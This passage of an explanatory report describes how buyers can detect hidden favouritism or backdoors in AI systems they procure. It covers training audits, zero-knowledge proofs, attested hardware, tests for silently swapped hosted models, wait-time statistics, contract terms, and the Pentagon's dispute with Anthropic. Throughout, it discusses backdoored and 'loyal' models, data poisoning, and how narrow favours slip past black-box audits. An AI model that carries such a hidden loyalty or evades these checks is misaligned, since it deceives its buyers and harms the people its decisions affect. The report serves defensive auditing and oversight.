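| Joined two training runs and reported them as one | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data |
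| Invented checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints showed no trace of the data before them |
| Trained on extra, undeclared data | The weights moved unusually far, and retraining gave a different result |
| Skipped some of the declared data | Too many of the declared items had left no trace |

Undeclared data are the main worry for a buyer who suspects favouritism and the hardest of these to detect, because the auditor can't test for traces of text they haven't seen. The smallest addition in the experiment was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The 250 documents that backdoored larger models in Anthropic's experiment came to about 290,000 tokens, roughly 85 times fewer. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect such small additions or inserted backdoors. It also can't detect small direct changes to the weights.

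Retraining randomly chosen segments doesn't solve this. If the seller tampered with only one segment of 18, an auditor who retrains three has a one-in-six chance of picking it, and has to repeat a sixth of the training to get that chance. Even if the auditor picks that segment, a small addition might change the weights by less than the error the auditor has to allow for.

The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either, because the data don't exist before training starts. The seller also has to trust the auditor with its data, code and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* says commercial concerns may make developers hesitate to reveal them.

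### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a seller prove the result of a calculation without revealing the inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training. The seller publishes a cryptographic commitment to the data, which works like a checksum, and uses public random numbers to decide the order of the data. For each batch, the seller produces a proof that the new weights follow from the previous weights and the committed data. At the end, the seller publishes all the proofs and a commitment to the final weights. The buyer learns the network's structure, but not its weights or data.

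The buyer can then ask questions about the hidden data or weights, and the seller has to prove each answer. For a film recommender, proving a film's rank to within one percentage point cost about $11. Checking 1,020 training images for copied work cost $108. The most thorough audit cost $8,456. In it, the researchers trained the recommender twice so that an auditor could measure the effect of changing its inputs or settings. A buyer could similarly ask for proof of how often the training data mention each bidder.

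Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one is slow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it runs for a long time, often involves random choices and builds each step on the results of the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of an image network. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports on a system for larger language models that proves fine-tuning in which the seller trains only a small addition to an existing model.

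| What the seller proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one image | MobileNet v2, a small image classifier | 48 to 328 seconds, depending on precision |
| One training iteration | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |

At the highest precision, proving a single training pass through the 15,557 skin images in one of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' datasets would take 59 days on one machine. For the language models, proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would therefore need up to three days of proving, which a seller might accept for an important contract. At the same ratio, proving 30 days of training would take 82 years on the same hardware.

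In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim only 17 to 31 seconds per step, with proofs tied to a list of the data's sources and licences. But Xia and colleagues found no model size reported for that result, and the preprint contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. A buyer shouldn't rely on these figures until someone else has reproduced them.

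These systems prove a calculation done with rounded numbers. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' experiments, the rounding lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the buyer has to use the same rounded model, because the proof doesn't cover a more precise version that the seller delivers instead.

Liang and colleagues use the phrase "proof of training" for something much narrower. The auditor chooses how to score the model, the seller commits to its weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test cases. The seller proves the score that those weights achieve. If $S_0$ and $S_1$ are cases that involve two different groups, the score can be the difference

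$$v = L(S_0) - L(S_1),$$

so a hosted seller could prove the result of a paired test without revealing its model. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times don't cover the complete audit. The proof establishes that the seller didn't change the model after seeing the questions, but nothing about how it trained the model.

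### An honest proof of dishonest data

Even a perfect proof shows only which data the seller used. If the same bidder wins too many of the 10,000 past tenders the seller declares, the proof will be valid, but the assistant will still learn to favour that bidder. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against poisoned data. The buyer still has to inspect the data, or at least ask the right questions about them, and needs a list of suspects to do so.

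*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a method that comes closer to proving fairness itself. Confidential-PROFITT lets a seller prove that its training obeyed a fairness rule without revealing the data. It works only for decision trees, so it might suit a simple loan model but not a language model. The proof also covers only the groups named in the rule, so proving equal treatment for men and women doesn't show whether the model treats one broker's customers the same as everyone else's.

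### Training on attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and certify what they ran. The chip maker builds a secret key into each processor. When the seller starts the training program, the processor calculates the program's checksum and signs it with this key. The program reads the data, records its checksum and trains the model. The processor then signs a statement that links the program, the data and the final weights. The buyer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key.

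Xia and colleagues describe such hardware as fast compared with zero-knowledge proofs, but it requires trust in the chip maker and in the design of the protected area. The seller may also have the processors in its own building, so a weakness that can be exploited only by tampering with the machine would be most useful to the seller.

Akgül and colleagues argue that attested hardware alone can't prove which data a seller used. That is true if the processor certifies only the code and certain fixed values, as in their design. But if the program also records a checksum of everything it reads, the seller can't secretly add even 250 documents, an addition so small that Choi and colleagues' method would probably miss it. Someone still has to read the program to make sure it records the checksum, and to read the data.

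For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the certificate would also have to cover the simulator and the reward. This is easier than adapting Choi and colleagues' method, because a certificate doesn't require anyone to know the data in advance.

### An evaluator inside the company

An outside evaluator who works on site at the developer can see things that the files don't record. If Volkswagen's engineers had been able to take their objections to an outsider they trusted, the scheme might have ended years earlier.

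The evaluator needs independent access to the training systems. Before training, they record checksums of the data and store them off-site. During training, they review changes to the data and code and ask staff about them. Before release, they confirm that the model going to customers is the one that passed the tests. These checks depend on management granting access and staff answering honestly.

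Banerjee and Aarne recommend several internal safeguards against tampering, mostly by spies and rogue employees. They don't assess how well each would work against executives, who can often override such controls, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Safeguard | Against a dishonest engineer | If the leadership is the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve changes to data and each release | Strong | Works only if one of them is an outsider |
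| Storage that nobody can overwrite | Strong | Works only if outsiders hold the checksums |
| Signed checkpoints and regular checks of the model in use | Strong | Works only if an outsider runs the checks |
| Planted bad samples that the data filters should catch | Useful | Fails, because the leadership can add data after the filters |
| Separate teams for separate filters | Useful | May backfire, because fewer employees see the whole process |

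A safeguard works against a dishonest leadership only if someone the leadership can't dismiss controls part of it. An evaluator whom the company pays and can dismiss at a week's notice doesn't meet this condition.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match this, the news agency ANI reported. A buyer of either company's models should ask whether the evaluators have started work, which systems they can log into, whether they may report to customers without the company's approval, and what they are looking for. An evaluator who measures whether a model could help with cyberattacks may never look at how it treats the company's business partners.

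### Retraining by the buyer

The buyer can also retrain the model from the seller's data and code, using its own machines and random numbers, and put that copy into service instead of the seller's. This removes anything the seller hid only in the delivered weights, including the undetectable backdoor in the random numbers, without the buyer having to find it. A favour in the data, the reward or the simulator will survive, because the buyer's copy learns it too.

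Choi and colleagues consider full retraining too expensive for routine checks of large models. A government that checked every developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. But a traffic controller is usually a small network, and a city with SUMO and a few rented machines could probably retrain one. The city can also change the training setup, for example by removing the fleet's identification code from the inputs.

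Even if the city prefers to keep the seller's controller, retraining gives the city an unrigged version to compare it with, provided the declared recipe is clean. Controllers trained from the same recipe differ by chance, so the city needs several. Suppose it trains 19 and runs the same paired tests on them and the seller's. If the seller's controller came from the declared recipe, it would have only a 1-in-20 chance of favouring the fleet more than all the others do. If the seller's controller is a clear outlier, that would suggest the seller did something it hasn't declared.

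Buyers with a larger model could pay two independent firms to repeat the training. Xia and colleagues mention such schemes, in which a referee settles any disagreement and only one of the firms has to be honest. The firms need software that removes the random differences between runs, so that honest results match exactly. This costs about twice as much as the original training, compared with 1,000 times as much for a zero-knowledge proof.

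An office assistant is often an open language model with a comparatively small amount of further training. Lamerton and Roger, for instance, trained their loyal models on about 60,000 conversations, and a buyer could repeat a run of that size. The buyer would still have to trust both the conversations and the maker of the open model. That is an improvement if the city has read the conversations and the maker has no interest in who wins the city's contracts.

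## Watching the system after installation

A buyer who has tested a controller, or even retrained it, has learned about one version at one time. The seller can then change it, as Volkswagen did when it refined its defeat device through a maintenance update. A hosted model can also change by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recount that infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded its model Claude's answers in 2025. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one version. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software queries a hosted model.)

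After installation, the buyer can check whether the system is still the version that passed testing and measure who gains from its decisions. The first check is much easier if the buyer has the model file.

### Checking a delivered file

The buyer calculates the file's checksum at acceptance and again whenever the controller starts. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. The check takes seconds and is almost never wrong.

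The checksum has to cover the program, the settings and any stored tables as well as the weights. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of Grok with altered system instructions (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. None of these changes required altering the weights.

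The city should install the file itself, because relying on a checksum reported by a sealed cabinet means trusting the seller. If the controller keeps learning in use, its checksum will keep changing, so the city should switch that learning off and treat each retrained version as an update.

A new checksum doesn't show what changed, so every update needs another acceptance test with new secret scenes. The city can also run the old and new versions through the same scenes in an exactly repeatable simulator and list every decision that differs. If the seller describes an update as better timing for pedestrians, but most of the changed decisions involve one operator's vans, the seller should explain why. This comparison can't detect favouritism that is the same in both versions.

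The test is still worth running when average performance improves. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which 58.8% of combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy after an update to a hosted model. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions got worse. Panin's article is an opinion piece in favour of running models on one's own hardware, and neither figure measures favouritism. But the figures suggest that an update can change many individual decisions, regardless of its effect on average performance.

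### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

With a hosted model, the buyer can check only the model's answers. Some resellers don't supply the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. About 45.8% of the endpoints in *Real Money, Fake Models* failed verification, according to Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). These were unofficial resellers, so the figure is weak evidence about companies that host their own models. The resellers probably swapped models to save money, but the same tests can detect a swap made for any reason.

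Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. If $\bar k_{AA}$ and $\bar k_{BB}$ are the average agreement within each set of answers, and $\bar k_{AB}$ the average agreement between the sets, the statistic is

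$$D = \bar k_{AA} + \bar k_{BB} - 2\bar k_{AB}.$$

A buyer can check whether an endpoint serves the expected model by comparing a set of its outputs with a set from a trusted copy of that model. Gao and colleagues' test measures the statistical distance between the two sets, which is close to zero if both come from the same model. At 5% significance, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, such as ones with less precise weights. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed. Some of those differed from Meta's weights by more than a different model would have.

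A provider may also send only some requests to another model, which makes the change harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues test for this by asking the service for random digits or strings, because each language model's choices are biased in their own way. When another model supplied 30% of the answers, they detected it with 80 requests 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too alike to tell apart. The number of requests their standard test needs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of answers replaced, so halving that share requires about four times as many requests.

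Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. For the word at position $t$, let $s_t$ be the surprise (the negative logarithm of the word's probability), $H_t$ its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The score of an answer is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

The auditor first adjusts for the service's randomness setting, then counts the answers that score above 3. The test raised an alarm when the count in 200 answers exceeded a threshold, which ranged from five to eight across the four experimental set-ups. It rarely flagged any of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When an older release of the same model wrote a quarter of the 200 answers, the test detected this 73% to 98% of the time in three of four combinations of provider and settings. In the fourth, where the developer's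 own platform supplied long answers at its default settings, the detection rate was only 7%.

Mei and colleagues also report that adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao's, never detected 10% replacement with 200 requests. The other test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), ranks each answer among many that a trusted copy gives to the same prompt. The comparison was demanding for both tests because Mei's group set every alarm threshold high enough to tolerate many undocumented but legitimate settings. A buyer whose contract fixes those settings can use a lower threshold and should detect more.

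Most of these methods need a trusted copy, which the buyer of a proprietary model doesn't have. The buyer can instead save the model's answers on the day of the acceptance test and compare later answers with them. Chauvin and Lalanne's group made this comparison very cheap to run by using prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. Chauvin and Le Merrer's group track the probabilities of the first word directly, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach supplied those probabilities.

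| Test | Compares the service with | Requests per check | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A trusted copy or earlier answers | 250 | Median power 77.4%, with 5% false alarms |
| Mei and colleagues | The advertised model's weights | 200 | At 10% replacement, power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false alarms |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trusted access to the advertised model | 80 | At 30% replacement, mean power 85%, with 1.7% false alarms |
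| Chauvin and Lalanne's group | Earlier answers | 15 | 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
| Chauvin and Le Merrer's group | Earlier word probabilities | 10 | 0.915 on the same scale |

Changes are common. Chauvin and Lalanne's group used nearly tied words and found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. In one case, the provider's public change log confirmed that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a different one twice the size. Chauvin and Le Merrer's group used word probabilities and identified 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in just over four months. The group asked several providers to explain earlier suspected changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

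None of these tests can distinguish a new favour from new hardware. Zhang and colleagues could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, apparently because of differences in precision and software. A buyer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to repeat the paired tests, not as evidence against the seller. A weekly test at 5% significance will also raise two or three false alarms a year, so the buyer should repeat the version test before the paired tests. If there is no alarm, the acceptance results probably still apply, but any favour they missed is probably still there too.

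### Measuring who waits on the street

The city can also measure favouritism directly, without knowing which version is running, by comparing how long one fleet waits with how long similar vehicles wait. On the street it can't run the same scene twice, as it did in the paired tests before acceptance, so it has to compare two groups of trips. Both groups vary at random, which doubles the number needed. With a 10-second gap, a standard deviation of 30 seconds, 5% significance and 80% power, each group needs

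$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 30^2}{10^2} \approx 142$$

trips. The favoured fleet makes 2,000 trips a day, so this takes less than two hours.

The city can check many fleets without knowing which one to suspect. If it checks 200, it has to lower the significance level, as it did when it tested many conditions before acceptance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% for each fleet. The value 1.96 in the formula then rises to 3.66, and the number of trips required per group rises to about 365. For 2,000 fleets, it would be about 460. Checking more fleets adds little cost because the required number of trips rises slowly and the vehicles are on the road anyway. In an acceptance test, the city would have to pay for a new set of runs for each additional fleet.

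Weekly screening multiplies the number of tests again. For 200 fleets over 52 weeks, the same correction raises the requirement to about 530 trips per group, which is still only a few hours of the large fleet's traffic.

### Separating a favour from route and hour

Finding vehicles that are really comparable is much harder. Suppose every vehicle waits 30 seconds on main roads and 50 on side streets, whoever operates it. If the fleet makes 80% of its trips on main roads and other traffic makes 50%, the fleet waits 34 seconds on average and the others 40. An honest controller then appears to favour the fleet by 6 seconds. More data won't help, because the gap is real but comes from the mix of roads rather than favouritism. With 2,000 trips in each group, the gap would be more than six standard errors from zero.

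The city should therefore compare vehicles at the same junction, coming from the same direction at the same hour. If $k$ stands for one such combination, $w_k$ for its share of the fleet's trips, and $\bar W$ for a mean wait, the estimated favour is

$$\hat\delta = \sum_k w_k\left(\bar W_{\text{other},k} - \bar W_{\text{fleet},k}\right).$$

In the example this is zero, since fleet vehicles wait as long as others on each kind of road.

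The city should compare fleet vans with vehicles that arrived when no fleet van was near the junction. When a light turns green early for a van, the cars in the same queue leave early too, so comparing the van with them would hide the favouritism.

Matching can also hide a real favour. If the controller gives the road from the fleet's depot more green time all day, everyone on that road benefits, and the vans do no better than the vehicles they are matched with. The city can detect this by comparing the depot road's green time with that of other roads with similar traffic. Measurements from before the installation also help. If the fleet already waited 6 seconds less than other traffic under the old signals, the same gap afterwards is not by itself evidence that the new controller favours the fleet.

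If vehicles transmit an identifying code, an experiment gives the clearest answer. On randomly chosen days, the city sends the controller the same neutral code in place of every operator's own, except for buses and ambulances. The fleet drives similar routes at similar hours on both kinds of day, so if its advantage disappears on the neutral-code days, the codes must have caused it. Weather and traffic differ from day to day, so the experiment should run for several weeks. It tests only the code, not other features the controller might use to recognise a van.

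### Favours that outcome statistics miss

Live statistics are as poor as paired tests at finding rare favours. If the controller helps the fleet in only 1% of trips, an overall comparison needs about 1.4 million trips per group, which the fleet would take almost two years to make. If the comparison includes only trips made under the condition that triggers the favour, 142 per group are again enough, and the fleet would make those in about a week.

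Dividing the data this way doesn't help when there are few decisions. Suppose an office assistant recommends winners for four large contracts a year, and a bidder who should win a quarter of them wins half. At the same error rates, the city would need about 26 contracts, or six and a half years, to detect the favouritism. The city should have a person or a model from another company assess such decisions before they take effect.

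The city may also group the vehicles wrongly. A delivery company's vans may belong to dozens of subcontractors, none of which makes enough trips to stand out. Grouping vehicles by depot, type and destination as well as by owner requires more tests, but that is a small drawback. A connection that appears in none of the city's records will remain hidden.

Even a listed fleet can benefit for a while before the city notices. A fleet that makes 20 trips a day takes about 18 days to reach 365 trips. This delay is acceptable when the benefit is a few seconds at traffic lights, but a wrongly awarded contract may be hard to undo.

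### Records and measurements the seller doesn't control

For each vehicle at each junction, the city should log the arrival and departure times, the direction, the code sent to the controller, the state of the lights and the checksum of the version in use. If 100,000 daily trips each pass ten junctions and each record takes 200 bytes, the log grows by 200 megabytes a day, which is cheap to store. Because the records reveal people's movements, the city should replace the number plates of private vehicles with random labels and limit how long it keeps the records.

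The city also needs the controller's full inputs and memory, and a copy of every version used, so that it can replay a suspicious scene later. For an office assistant, the log should contain the complete request (including system instructions and attached documents), the answer, and the staff's final decision. The contract has to give the buyer the right to these records.

Like the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars on the road, the city should measure with its own equipment, such as cameras or road sensors, rather than rely on the controller's reports. A monitor that depends on the seller's data can also stop working without warning. Search Engine Journal's *The Shortcut Behind Some AI Optimization Tools* describes products that read an undocumented data field to show what ChatGPT searched for. When OpenAI released a new model in March 2026, the field disappeared and the tools suddenly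 lost their main source. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had removed it deliberately.

Rival delivery companies could supply location records from their own vans. Because these companies have an interest in the result, the city should check a sample of the records against data from its own sensors. Whoever analyses the data shouldn't work for the seller or any of the fleets.

### What to switch to

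An alarm is of little use to a buyer who can't do without the system. The simplest fallback for traffic signals is a fixed timetable, which can't favour a van by its identity because it takes no information from vehicles. But if the timetable raises the mean delay from 40 to 50 seconds, 100,000 daily trips will take about 278 hours longer in total. The favour in the example shifts only about five and a half hours a day from other drivers to the fleet.

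The city should therefore start with less disruptive measures. It can replace the operators' codes with a neutral code while it investigates, or go back to the last accepted version if the gap appeared after an update. But if the controller endangers people, as the rigged car in *Stop-and-Go* did, the city should switch to the timetable immediately.

For office assistants, many companies use a gateway, a program that passes requests to one of several models and switches to another when one fails. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that a gateway that reacts to error messages misses answers that are valid but worse. A biased recommendation is also a valid answer, so the buyer's own outcome statistics have to trigger the switch. The second model should come from a different company, since two models from the same seller could share the same hidden bias.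 The gateway also needs protection, because in October 2026 attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, that stole access keys.

Replacing a model can take weeks. Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un singur click* reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey in which 47% of respondents said their organisation had replaced a model in a working system within the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least several weeks of extra technical work, and 45% got worse results, had to rebuild part of the application or went back to the old model. A buyer should therefore set up the fallback before accepting the main system, run the same paired tests on the fallback, and use it for real work for a day every few months.

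## What the contract and the law can add

A buyer needs the seller's permission for most of these checks, and should get it in writing before signing, while the seller still wants the sale.

### Terms that make the checks possible

| Term | What the buyer can then do | Cost to the seller | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights and training records | Look inside the network, read the data, retrain | Staff time and a risk of theft | Trade secrets |
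| Unannounced tests, some under other names | Compare the auditor's answers with a customer's | Small | Tests can look like misuse |
| Notice of updates, with the old version kept available | Test each version before it goes live | Slower releases, upkeep of old versions | Security fixes can't wait |
| Complete logs | Replay decisions and measure who gains | Storage | Logs contain private instructions and personal data |
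| Disclosure of interests | List the possible beneficiaries | Staff time | Customers' names are confidential |
| Freedom to use other suppliers | Compare models and switch | Loss of exclusivity | Discounts depend on volume |
| Remedies without proof of intent | Recover money when a test fails | Paying for some honest faults | An honest seller may be punished |

Most of these objections have a workable answer. The seller can install an urgent security fix at once if the buyer may test it within a week and go back to the old version. The seller can give its customer list only to the auditor, who compares it with the parties the system's decisions affect. The seller should have to keep that list up to date because its parent company might, for example, buy a delivery firm in the third year of the contract.

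Trade secrets are a more serious matter. A model that cost 100 million dollars to train may fit on one portable drive, so a careless auditor could do enormous damage. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, however, a seller can show a secret to an auditor without losing legal protection, as long as it takes reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A confidentiality agreement is a normal measure of this kind. The auditor can also work on the seller's premises, on a computer without a network connection, and agree not to work for a competitor for two years. A public buyer should leave the material with the auditor, since citizens may be able to request documents that the buyer holds.

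The objection doesn't justify refusing the other items in the table. The buyer can run paired tests, keep logs and learn who owns the seller without access to the model's weights.

A small buyer may have no bargaining power against a large AI company, which will offer its standard terms or nothing. Buyers of the same product can share an audit. If the audit costs 200,000 dollars (an invented figure), 50 cities with the same traffic controller would pay 4,000 dollars each. Each city would have to check that it runs the version the auditor examined.

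### Remedies without proof of intent

Rigging pays when the gain $G$ exceeds $qC$, the chance of discovery times the cost of being found out. If the buyer must also prove intent, and manages this in a share $s$ of the cases it discovers, rigging pays when

$$G > q\,s\,C.$$

Suppose a seller gains 4 million dollars by rigging its system, has a 30% chance of being caught and would lose 20 million if it were. Its expected loss is 6 million, so rigging doesn't pay. If buyers must also prove intent, and can do so in only a quarter of the cases they discover, the expected loss falls to 1.5 million and rigging becomes profitable. Intent is hard to prove when the rule favouring the seller is somewhere in a neural network and the e-mails are on the seller's computers.

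The contract can instead define a breach by its result. The city could require that no operator's vehicles have an average wait more than 2 seconds shorter than that of comparable vehicles at the same junction and hour, apart from priorities listed in the contract. The seller would then be in breach whether it planned the favour, an employee inserted it, or training produced it by accident.

An honest seller needs protection from false alarms. Requiring a second, independent test before any penalty lowers the risk from one in 20 to one in 400 at 5% significance. The remedies can also increase in steps. After a confirmed failure, the seller restores the last accepted version and pays for the tests. If the favouritism persists, the seller refunds part of the price and eventually pays for a replacement. The contract can reserve the largest penalty for a false written answer, which the buyer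 can prove from documents.

### Defeat-device law as a model

Emissions law already defines a banned device by its effect. In the US regulations, a defeat device is an emission-control device that makes the controls less effective under conditions that drivers can expect in normal use. The EU's Regulation 715/2007, which the newer Euro 7 rules are gradually replacing, defines it very similarly. Neither definition requires the device to recognise a test, as Volkswagen's did. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union classed diesel software as a defeat device because it cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and colder weather is normal in Europe.

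Ferrara argues that using the term "defeat device" for AI brings in an established system of enforcement, with strict liability, checks on products after sale and rights for third parties to take action. In Germany, for example, a 2023 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice lets people who bought cars with unlawful defeat devices claim 5% to 15% of the price if the manufacturer was merely negligent.

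A contract can borrow the structure. The seller lists every input that changes how the system treats a party and gives a reason for each, and any such input left off the list is a breach. But the buyer shouldn't copy the whole definition. Both the US and the EU rules exempt devices that operate under conditions largely covered by the official test, because the test then measures their effect. This exemption would allow the rigged traffic controller if the favoured vans took part in a test of mean delay.

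These laws apply only to engines, so no court can use them against an AI traffic controller or office assistant. A buyer gets the same protection only by writing it into the contract.

### What the rules on AI cover

US federal agencies had rules on buying AI before the dispute with Anthropic. In April 2025, the White House budget office told them in memorandum M-25-22 to write contracts that let them monitor and test AI systems, require notice of new AI features, and avoid dependence on one supplier. These instructions support several terms in the table, but they don't include looking for a hidden beneficiary.

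Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, comes closer. It bars developers of language models from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A hidden loyalty to a politician would probably break this rule, but a hidden preference for a cloud provider probably wouldn't. The order lets sellers show compliance with documents such as system prompts and evaluations, and tells agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable. If an agency ends a contract because the seller broke the rules, the seller pays to remove the model, which is a useful term for other buyers too.

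The US government can also use the False Claims Act to recover three times its losses from a supplier that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Recklessness about the truth counts as knowing, so the government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. A written declaration from the supplier that the system has no undisclosed beneficiary would give the government a specific statement to test in court.

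The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in road traffic management, so some AI traffic controllers qualify. A procurement assistant that ranks bids isn't on the list. Sellers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, build in logging and examine their training data for bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for the listed uses until December 2027.

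Even then, the Act will do little about hidden favouritism. It requires sellers to examine only biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. A 10-second advantage for one delivery fleet will usually do none of these. The Act also requires systems to resist tampering by unauthorised third parties, but this doesn't cover a seller that rigs its own product. Most sellers on the list assess their own compliance. Authorities can demand training data and, under stricter conditions, source code, but the Act gives the buyer no such right.

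State laws have other aims. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. It also protects some employees who report such dangers. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that discriminates against protected groups. Neither law covers a model that secretly favours a particular bidder or fleet. A seller may well offer a report from a state-required audit. The buyer should check what the auditor had to look for, because a clean report on catastrophic risk or discrimination is no evidence about commercial favouritism.

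None of these rules specifically forbids hidden commercial favouritism in an AI system. General laws against fraud and deceptive trade still apply, but the buyer has to discover the favouritism and then show that the seller misled them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government, unlike other buyers, can declare a supplier a security risk and exclude it from other companies' defence contracts as well. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, did this to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. One stated reason was fear of a hidden backdoor.

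Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the background in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary who heads the Pentagon, ordered an "any lawful use" term into all its contracts for AI services.

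Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use a law that would compel it to provide its services as essential to national security.

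Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also cited the company's contract terms, its statements to the press, and an occasion when its leadership questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

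Anthropic replied that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the government's systems, and can't see what users ask it. The model doesn't change on its own. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before they approve it. The government submitted nothing to rebut this. On 17 March Michael still declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter the model or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he left this claim out and discussed only the risk in updates.

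Anthropic's evidence addresses the fear of a remote switch, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a rule already in the weights needs no later access. The Pentagon's tests compare the model's behaviour on realistic prompts with earlier results, and Lamerton and Roger's audits show that black-box questioning can easily miss a narrow loyalty. A poisoned update was therefore technically possible. But any AI supplier could deliver one, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

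### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws at once, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Must the risk involve malice? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
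| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

The first law concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. She found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, including explaining why milder measures would not be enough.

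Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

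The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael announced after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He was right insofar as Lin's ruling left the other designation in place.

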